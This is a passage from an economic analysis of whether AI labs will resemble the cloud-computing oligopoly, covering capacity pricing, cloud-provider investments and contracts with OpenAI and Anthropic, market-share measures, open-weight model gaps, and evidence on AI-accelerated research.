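The result depends on firms building the right amount. If the three firms overestimate demand and build 30 units each, no single price is stable. Each firm gains by undercutting the others until prices are so low that it would do better to charge more and serve the customers the others lack the capacity for. On average, each takes in 400 for capacity that cost 600. If each builds 50 units, any two of them can serve the whole market and the price falls to zero. Kreps and Scheinkman reported that many colleagues expected uncertain demand to change the result dramatically, and left the question open. This is a serious limitation for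 AI, where the labs' own forecasts of demand vary widely.

Capacity must also be hard to increase at short notice for the Cournot price to hold. In Boccard and Wauthy's model, firms can exceed their capacity at an extra cost per unit. If that cost is at least the Cournot price, the price doesn't change, but if it is lower, the market price falls to match it. Suppose a lab that ran out of machines could immediately rent more for 25 a unit. The price would fall from 40 to 25, and with equal shares each firm would earn only 125 towards its fixed cost of 300.

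Labs already have a reserve of this kind in the machines they use for research. In Amodei's example, half of a lab's compute goes to training, and the lab could switch some of it to serving customers. It would have to give up some research, which is a large sacrifice while each training run produces a much better model but a small one once progress slows. Margins that depend on scarce capacity would then come under pressure at the stage Narayanan and Kapur have in mind, when training brings smaller gains and labs compete on price. Software that gets more tokens from each machine also adds capacity, without anyone having to order more machines in advance.

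The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that scarce compute will keep the labs' gross margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur expect the scarcity to be temporary. Even if the scarcity lasts, a lab that rents its machines may lose much of that margin when its contract ends, because their owner can raise the rent.

### Whether regulation kept earlier margins low

Kshirsagar blames regulators for the thin margins of railroads and telecoms, but adds that the owners knew little about their customers. American railroads charged by weight and distance and could not see which farms were most profitable. Sellers of AI models can see from usage which applications are succeeding and launch competing ones.

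The dates weaken the case that regulation held down railroad profits. The industry was already consolidating after the crash of 1873, but Kshirsagar notes that Congress didn't pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887 and that its limits took effect nearly two decades after that. Airlines kept earning thin margins after the United States deregulated them in 1978, which suggests that competition can hold profits down without regulation.

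A price cap matters only when sellers could otherwise charge more, so if three labs are undercutting one another, the lack of a cap does not raise token prices. Kshirsagar's point is more useful for predicting what the labs will do next, because no regulator currently stops them from entering their customers' businesses.

### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur see only two ways out of the commodity trap. One is monopoly, which they expect only if a lab's models begin improving themselves and leave every rival behind, and they find that highly implausible. Stiglitz's result suggests that they dismiss monopoly too quickly, because price competition could also drive out all sellers but one.

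The other way is to move "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling products and services built on them. The labs have started with products such as ChatGPT, which has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They are also building AI into the systems where companies keep their records, and sending engineers to redesign how customers work.

The most ambitious products are agents sold as digital workers. Narayanan and Kapur cite Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company. An agent that works with every team in a business learns things nobody has written down, and could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". The potential market is also larger, because a lab selling digital workers competes for a company's spending on wages as well as technology.

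A lab at this level could charge for results. The transcription business might pay for each transcript its customer accepts instead of paying for 12,000 tokens. That works when both sides can check the result, but many jobs are harder to measure. If a lab charges for each customer complaint it resolves, the customer has a reason to combine several complaints into one request, and the lab has a reason to close requests without solving the problem.

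Stancil is less confident that products will protect the labs. Programming tools are cheap to build, and Claude Code already has popular open-source rivals. When Anthropic tried to remove its best model, Fable, from its flat-rate Claude Code plans, customers protested, some began looking at OpenAI's competing tool, and Anthropic backed down. On this view, a product gives a lab pricing power only if it is harder to leave than the underlying model. Stancil suggests, half in jest, that labs will have to make their products as complicated and hard to leave as other enterprise software.

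The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo think most of the value will go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that put models to use. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree but reply that a lab can become one of those firms. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicts that labs will let their API businesses decline and reserve their best models for expensive products, while most customers use open models.

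The labs may have only limited time to make the move. According to *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026), businesses are now choosing which models to build into their operations, while heavy investment supports low prices and rapid expansion. It is unclear whether those customers would stay if the investment proved unsustainable.

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for these customers with Microsoft and Google, which already supply much of the software that businesses use. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant when a customer renews its office software, and Google can do the same with Gemini, so the AI appears to cost nothing extra. The independent labs have to persuade customers to budget separately for their AI, and they often rent their machines from these same competitors.

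## The view that AI extends the cloud business under the same owners

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent machines to the AI labs, own shares in them and sell their models to businesses. On a third reading of the comparison, AI is therefore an addition to what the winners of the 2010s cloud market already sell, rather than a separate market for which cloud is a precedent. If that is right, the number of labs that survive matters less than how much of the labs' revenue passes to these three companies.

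### Models as one more cloud service

In *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, MIT researchers Tan and Thelen (2025) describe in detail how the cloud business came to include AI. Cloud providers sold their own managed services and relied on outside software companies, such as SAP and Databricks, to fill gaps in their range. These companies' programs ran on the providers' machines. Tan and Thelen count OpenAI and Anthropic among these outside companies.

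Under an arrangement called semivertical integration, a cloud provider owns its data centres and designs some of its own chips, but works with several partners at each level because the best technology at any level can soon lose its lead. The provider sometimes invests in a partner to keep that partner from working too closely with a competing cloud.

Issues in Science and Technology (2025) points out that infrastructure providers and internet companies were in separate industries in the early internet boom. Google now designs AI chips, sells access to Gemini and uses Gemini in its own products.

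The hyperscalers could gain under either of the two earlier forecasts. If Amodei is right and a few labs earn good margins, the hyperscalers that own shares in those labs will benefit. If price competition eliminates those margins, the models will still need machines to run on, which the hyperscalers rent out.

### What the contracts contain

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They blacked out many names and figures and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

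By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The investors stood to gain if the labs' value rose and had rights to some of the labs' revenue. In return for the investments, the labs promised to spend much of the money with the company that had provided it, which FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested.

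Circular spending lowers the investor's risk. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends it all on the provider's machines, and serving the lab costs the provider $2.5 billion. The provider gets $4 billion of shares for a net $2.5 billion and reports $4 billion of extra revenue. One provider said internally that it could also resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

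Some contracts limited how the labs could sell their models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model through its own API before it was available on the partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for its direct customers.

The cloud providers could also watch the labs, much as Kshirsagar says the labs can watch their own customers. At least one could see its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" to having a competitive model of its own.

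### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone. The two companies reaffirmed the exclusivity in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

The arrangement then loosened in stages. In mid-2025, OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud as well, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). That October, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI run products on other clouds as long as customers did not reach them through an API. A month later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS, according to *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*.

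In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents. Microsoft disputed the deal but did not sue.

The table combines the new terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April with details from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

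| Term | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds that may sell OpenAI's models | Azure only | Any, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI on models it resells | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% until 2030, up to a total cap |

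On these terms, if a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft owes OpenAI no share of it. If OpenAI makes the same sale directly, it keeps $80 and pays Microsoft $20, until its payments reach the cap. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to win customers away from Azure.

OpenAI also wanted customers that Azure did not reach. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its access to large businesses, Index.vn reported. In October 2026 OpenAI brought its models to Google Cloud, making them available on all three major US cloud platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

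### Anthropic and its three clouds

Anthropic took money from Google and Amazon in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026 and had another $15 billion available for Anthropic under a financing facility. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says Anthropic can draw on this facility as Amazon delivers computing power. So as Anthropic's bill for Amazon's machines grows, more of Amazon's money becomes available to it.

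Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public. Anthropic has promised to buy computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and all three resell Claude.

The investors' shares give them little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, states that its business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights. A company that the founders control will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint most of the board.

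Amazon can still profit from Anthropic's growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. But Amazon cannot use that stake to decide where Anthropic buys computing power or sells Claude.

### How a cloud platform sells another company's model

Each of the three platforms has a catalogue of models that customers can use through their existing accounts. Amazon's is called Bedrock. The transcription business, which already keeps its recordings on Amazon's storage service, could choose Claude in Bedrock and pay for the tokens on its usual AWS bill.

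The lab appears to set the price. FTC staff quote a document in which a cloud provider lists the equal treatment it wanted from a lab, including equal prices, and adds "they set the pricing". The staff blacked out the names, but the remark makes most sense if "they" means the lab. With equal prices, a customer would decide whether to buy from the cloud provider or the lab based on convenience.

Even when the customer pays through a cloud provider, the lab can count as the seller in its own accounts. Under accounting rules, the seller, or principal, is the company that controls the product before the customer receives it. The principal records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its commission. Anthropic records the full price and lists the cloud provider's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI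 to the Punch*.

This choice raises Anthropic's reported gross margin. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud keeps $20 and running the model costs $40. Anthropic would report a gross margin of 60%. If it recorded only the $80 it received, the margin would be 50%, although it would have the same $40 left. The 20% share is an illustration, because FTC staff redacted the details of the revenue shares they found.

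Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. These sales grew from about $4.5 million in all of 2023 to $7.8 billion in those six months.

The clouds' large sales forces are one attraction for the labs. AWS had more than 60,000 employees working on customer relations in 2023, according to Tan and Thelen, while Anthropic has about 5,300 employees in total, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Another attraction is that many large customers have already committed their budgets to a cloud provider. In an interview with Haranas (2026) for *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, gave this reason for using the marketplaces.

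The arrangement has been good for AWS too. SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AWS's operating margin rose by about two percentage points in a single quarter, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Bedrock. But it also found that other cloud providers' margins had been flat or falling, so close ties to a lab do not guarantee a cloud provider higher margins.

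### Whether more suppliers make a lab independent

Investment by cloud companies has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from selling through rival clouds, and both now sell through all three. Anthropic also rents machines from SpaceX, under a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and has signed a 20-year lease on data-centre capacity in Kentucky. It does not depend on Amazon for most of its funding, since Amazon's $18 billion was about 13% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026.

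Anthropic has begun to sell a service much like a cloud platform's. According to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, the company charges for tokens plus 8 cents an hour to host a customer's agent, an hourly rate close to Amazon's original price for a rented machine.

Using several suppliers protects a lab from a price rise by any one of them, but not from a general shortage of computing power. According to Sacra, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

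Cecilia Rikap makes a stronger claim in her book *The Rulers*. According to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), she argues that almost all other companies must pay "intellectual rents" to Amazon, Google and Microsoft to compete. Large cloud bills alone do not prove this, because cloud providers have large costs of their own. The higher margin at AWS fits her argument, but the flat or falling margins elsewhere do not.

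*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, argues that lasting and intense competition in AI is possible, citing open models and a shift from up-front costs towards running costs. That shift makes it cheaper to enter the market, but a new lab still depends on the owners of the machines, because running costs are largely payments for computing power.

The cloud providers also depend on the labs. Microsoft made $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft has reduced its reliance on OpenAI's technology by building leading models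 of its own (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), but it would still have to replace OpenAI as a customer if OpenAI took its spending elsewhere.

### A supplier that is also a rival

According to Parameter, Google sells Gemini in competition with Anthropic's Claude, rents machines to Anthropic and reportedly owns about 14% of the company. The three-firm Cournot example helps compare the effects of owning shares in a rival with those of supplying its machines.

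Suppose one of the three firms is a cloud owner that holds 14% of another, a lab. The cloud owner bears part of the lab's loss whenever its own extra sales push down the market price, so it sells slightly less, and the price rises from 40 to 40.7. Now suppose instead that the cloud owner holds no shares but supplies the lab's machines at 8 per unit above cost. The lab's unit cost rises from 20 to 28, so it sells 14 units instead of 20, and the other two firms sell 22 each.

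| Link between the firms | Price | Cloud owner's profit before fixed cost | Lab's profit before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Cloud owner has 14% of the lab | 40.7 | 430 | 430 |
| Cloud owner overcharges the lab by 8 a unit | 42 | 596 | 196 |

The cloud owner's profit includes its share of the lab's profit in the second case and the overcharge in the third. A small stake barely weakens competition and leaves both firms slightly better off. The overcharge leaves the lab unable to cover its fixed cost of 300, but the lab could avoid the overcharge by renting from another cloud at a lower price. Anthropic's freedom to change suppliers therefore protects it more than a limit on Google's shareholding would.

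### What the overlap does to the comparison

When AI labs are among the cloud providers' largest customers, the cloud business's results are not independent evidence about AI. Part of Azure's recent growth is OpenAI's spending, and some of that money came from investors. An analyst who cites that growth as proof that AI will pay for itself is treating the labs' spending as evidence of their success. Cloud results from the 2010s do not have this problem, because the labs were too small then to affect them much.

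Because of the overlap, an analyst who adds the two businesses' revenues together can also overstate their size. In the earlier example, a customer paid $100 for Claude, the cloud kept $20 and running the model cost $40. If Anthropic rented the machines from the same cloud, it would report $100 of revenue and the cloud could report $60, although the customer spent only $100.

The AI and cloud businesses are also exposed to the same failures. If OpenAI could not raise enough money or find enough customers, and its payments to Microsoft halved, Microsoft would lose more than 5% of its revenue.

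## Entry, exit and market shares

Amodei expects three or four AI companies to survive because about that many survived in cloud computing. The cloud market began with more, but several of the largest American technology companies left within a few years of entering, including at least two that had planned to spend $1 billion. Their reasons for leaving matter to the comparison because an AI lab may not be able to leave the way they did.

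### The companies that left cloud

Hewlett-Packard launched its Helion cloud in May 2014, almost eight years after Amazon began renting out machines. iTnews' *HP to kill off Helion public cloud* mentions a reported plan to invest $1 billion and hire hundreds of engineers for a site in Seattle. According to Darrow (2015), in *Hewlett-Packard throws in the towel on public cloud*, HP then spent a year playing the business down. In October 2015 it announced that it would close the service on 31 January 2016.

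CRN's *HP's Helion Public Cloud Bursts, Set To Shut Down Jan. 31* quotes Bill Hilf, who ran HP's cloud unit, as saying the company would concentrate on managed and private clouds, which it could build or run for individual customers. Data Center Knowledge's *HP to Shutter Helion Public Cloud in January* says more bluntly that HP was closing the service because it found it hard to make a profit at public-cloud prices.

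Dell dropped its own public cloud in May 2013 and began reselling its partners' services. In 2014 Rackspace, for years one of Amazon's main rivals, stopped trying to match its prices. From 2015 it sold technical support to Azure and AWS customers, reasoning that they needed expert help more than another supplier of machines. Verizon bought the cloud company Terremark for $1.4 billion in 2011, but closed its public cloud service in April 2016 and kept a private one for large businesses. Cisco announced a $1 billion plan in 2014 to link many companies' clouds, but shut the service down in March 2017 and said it would instead help customers manage a mix of owned and rented machines.

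All five companies had other businesses, so leaving the market lost them some money and embarrassed them but did not threaten their survival. An independent AI lab has no older business, and is more likely to leave by selling itself or by letting another company hire its staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the lab Inflection, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

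Most AI exits may still be to come. Dell left the cloud market six years and nine months after Amazon opened EC2, and OpenAI's first API will be that old in March 2027. An analyst counting cloud companies at the equivalent point in that market's history would have included HP, Rackspace, Verizon and IBM.

### AWS's shrinking lead

Synergy Research Group estimates how much businesses spend on cloud infrastructure and which companies receive the money. Spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The table adds earlier quarters from *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

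| Quarter | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 30% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 62% |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

In early 2018 Synergy put AWS's market share at about 33%, Microsoft's at about 13% and Google's at about 6%. AWS's lead over Microsoft has since narrowed from about 20 points to seven, but AWS has never lost first place.

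Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results, which gives large firms extra weight. For these three companies, the total was about 1,290 in early 2018 and is about the same today. Their combined share has grown, but they divide it more evenly, and the two changes offset each other. The cloud market therefore supports Amodei's claim that a small group can last, but gives less support to the view that the first company in the market will dominate it.

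AWS lost share while its sales were growing by 39% a year, because its rivals grew faster. Its quarterly revenue rose by $13 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google Cloud's rose by $15.5 billion, or 103%. If both kept growing at those rates, Google Cloud would overtake AWS in about 13 months. But growth of 103% rarely lasts. Google's total also includes office software, which Synergy leaves out, and revenue from Anthropic, in which Google owns shares.

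New companies have also begun to enter the market. Synergy puts the share of SpaceX, which now includes xAI, at 3%, and those of Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, at 2% each. A 2% share of $168 billion is about $3.4 billion, far less than Anthropic's total sales, so Synergy evidently counts only part of Anthropic's sales as cloud infrastructure. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

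These arrivals weaken the argument that high entry costs protect cloud providers permanently. When customers suddenly wanted a different kind of machine, the incumbents could not supply enough of them, and investors funded new entrants to meet the demand. The same could happen to the leading AI labs if customers wanted something those labs had not built.

### Why measures of AI market share disagree

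By revenue, the usual measure, the contest is mainly between OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, though the comparison leaves out Google's Gemini. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about 16 months if it started with a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that Anthropic, once the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke, had become the Coke "for now".

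Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.4-fold in a year, which is much closer to OpenAI's usual pace than to Anthropic's.

Two other measures are common. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI supplier, and OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, counts tokens. Each measure can put a different supplier first. Suppose 100 businesses buy from three suppliers, and some buy from more than one.

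| Supplier | Businesses paying | Tokens sold | Price per million tokens | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60 | 20 billion | $5 | $100,000 |
| Lab B | 30 | 30 billion | $10 | $300,000 |
| Host of an open-weight model | 20 | 100 billion | $0.50 | $50,000 |

Lab A leads in adoption, Lab B in revenue and the host in tokens. The host sells two-thirds of the tokens but earns one-ninth of the revenue. The estimate cited earlier, that open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less than closed ones, implies a similar gap. If the 30% refers to tokens, open-weight models earn only about 4% of the revenue.

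Cloud resale distorts the figures further. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock pays AWS, so a count based on card payments and bills can miss the purchase, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Revenue understates the use of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share when customers buy them on Azure.

The best measure depends on the question. Revenue is best for judging which labs can pay for their next model. Adoption shows changes earlier, because a business often tries a supplier with a small order before committing. Token counts show how much routine work is moving to cheap models, but they are a poor guide to profits.

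### How often the lead changes

Amazon has led cloud for twenty years. In AI, first place among models has changed hands many times in less than four. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped many rankings in the spring of 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so that summer. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of every other public model, on the index used by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

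The commercial lead has been steadier. If Parekh is right, it has changed hands once. Customers seem to notice which model is best, but they react slowly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a period when its models had slipped in practical quality and OpenAI's had improved. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but its revenue still rose by almost half.

A cloud provider improves a service that its customers already run on, so a competitor with slightly better machines gains little at first. AI labs release new products every few months, and each release gives customers a reason to reconsider which lab they use. AWS's twenty years in first place are therefore weak evidence that today's leading lab will still lead in 2030.

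### Open-weight models as a way in

Open-source software offered a partial route into the cloud market. HP and Rackspace both built their clouds on OpenStack, which anyone could download for free and use to run a data centre. But a company using it still needed a data centre, and HP had to match Amazon's prices with far fewer customers to share its costs. A company that downloads an open-weight model also needs machines, but it can rent them by the hour, often from the hyperscalers.

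How much competition this creates depends on how good the free models are. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

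Earlier releases fall in a similar range. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The gap was much larger in 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combination of four tests, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably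 a better guide to how a model will handle a customer's own work.

How many months an open-weight model takes to catch up can determine whether a lab recovers the cost of training its own model. The model in Amodei's first example cost $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month above its running costs, so the lab needs four months to break even. If an open-weight model forced the price down to the running cost as soon as it caught up, the lab would just break even at Epoch AI's average gap. It would recover only about half the training cost at Kimi's 64-day gap, and at least twice the cost at a gap of eight to ten months.

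In practice the margin does not vanish as soon as an open model catches up, because many customers keep paying for closed models they could replace. The calculation still shows why the labs release models so often. Each new model has a limited time before anyone can download an equivalent.

Open-weight models may also be improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But some of their speed probably comes from learning from closed models' output, and a lab that relies on this would lose that source of improvement once it caught up.

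Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also gain an advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. A lab that only publishes its weights does not see what happens when people use them. Training on user feedback would revive the network effect that Goldstein and Salib dismissed. Interconnects expects open models to win repetitive jobs, such as automating a company's back office.

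### The argument for a single winner

Everything so far assumes that the followers can stay within a few months of the leader. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, might prevent this, because the lab with the best automated researchers could pull further ahead with each model.

Faster research does not by itself produce a single winner. Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead at today's pace. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, the leader gains an extra month of progress every month and is 16 months ahead after a year. If AI doubles both labs' speed at the same time, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of progress, but its rival can make that much progress in two months.

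In a third case, the rival gets each new tool four months after the leader does. It follows the same path four months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in that time. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to eight points on its index of AI ability. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would be worth 16 points, which customers might care about a good deal more.

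One lab can win outright only if it speeds up much more than the others, or if the whole field speeds up so sharply that a delay of a few months becomes decisive.

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which agents could build and train models themselves, and gives the date of that stage only as "20XX?".

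The warning is weaker evidence for a single winner than it may appear. Companies list many risks in a prospectus so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. And if a lab must close the loop just to keep up, Anthropic presumably thinks more than one lab could do it.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much research its agents can do alone. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

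OpenAI says the agents' performance is still uneven. This limits the total gain, because people still have to do whatever the agents cannot. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, the lab would work at most 1.85 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, it would have to give agents 90% of the work.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. Interviewees, however, complained that the agents had poor research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

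Finishing more tasks does not necessarily mean building better models sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of model improvement directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks studying internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration.

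Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, as the single-winner argument requires, or that it was making up lost ground. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

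Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does every research task that people can specify. He points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He thinks people would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to define, and that this work would determine how fast research moves.

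### Whether a lead can last

Knowledge has so far moved quickly between AI labs. Researchers change employers, papers describe new methods, and rivals can train on a released model's answers. The best evidence of how fast this happens is the record of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If AI-assisted research were already giving closed labs a growing private advantage, their models should be pulling further ahead of open-weight ones. There is no sign of this in Epoch AI's four-month average for 2026.

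Narayanan argues that when researchers all use similar AI models, their ideas grow more alike. He makes this point about scientific progress in general, but it suggests another reason why labs would find it harder to keep ahead of one another.

Public models may not show how far ahead a lab is, however. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. A lab that kept its best model for its own research could be pulling ahead while the public gap stayed at four months. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently Anthropic believes it knows things that its rivals do not know and could quickly use.

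To take the whole market, a lab far ahead of the rest would also need enough machines to serve it. In the Cournot example, each firm had the capacity to supply 20 units. If one firm had a much better product, it could charge more for its 20 units, but its rivals would still sell to everyone else until it had built or rented more capacity. A lab that won in research could therefore still share the market for a year or two, or longer if its rivals owned the data centres it needed.

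In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but does not expect runaway self-improvement. He sees two or perhaps three labs forming an oligopoly, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. His number is close to Amodei's, but he does not base it on a comparison with cloud computing.

Several observations could separate these views over the next year or two.

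| Observation | Favours one winner | Favours several firms | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight gap on private tests | It widens with each release | It holds steady or shrinks | Eight to ten months |
| Pace of research at each lab | One lab speeds up far more than the rest | Labs speed up together | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic; 1.4 with other labs included |
| Use of the best internal models | A lab keeps them for its own research | Labs sell them soon after training | Labs have stronger models than they sell |
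| First place among public models | One lab holds it for well over a year | It changes hands every few months | It changes hands every few months |

The two middle rows matter most and are the hardest for outsiders to observe. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme case of runaway improvement may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's figures come from one company, so METR or another evaluator would need to make the same measurements at OpenAI and Google to learn whether a lab is widening its lead.

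## Price cuts in cloud and in AI

Labs whose models are only a few months apart have to compete partly on price. Three cloud providers were in a similar position in 2014, when they rented out much the same machines.

### The price war of 2014

On 25 March 2014 Google cut prices by up to 53% on parts of its machine rental service, undercutting Amazon. Urs Hölzle, who led Google's cloud business, argued that rented machines should get cheaper as fast as hardware does. Amazon halved some of its prices within days, and Microsoft followed. According to The Register's *SHOCK and AWS*, the exchange took less than a month. Ben Uretsky, who ran the smaller cloud company DigitalOcean, pointed out that the providers all used similar hardware in similar data centres and had room to cut their profit margins.

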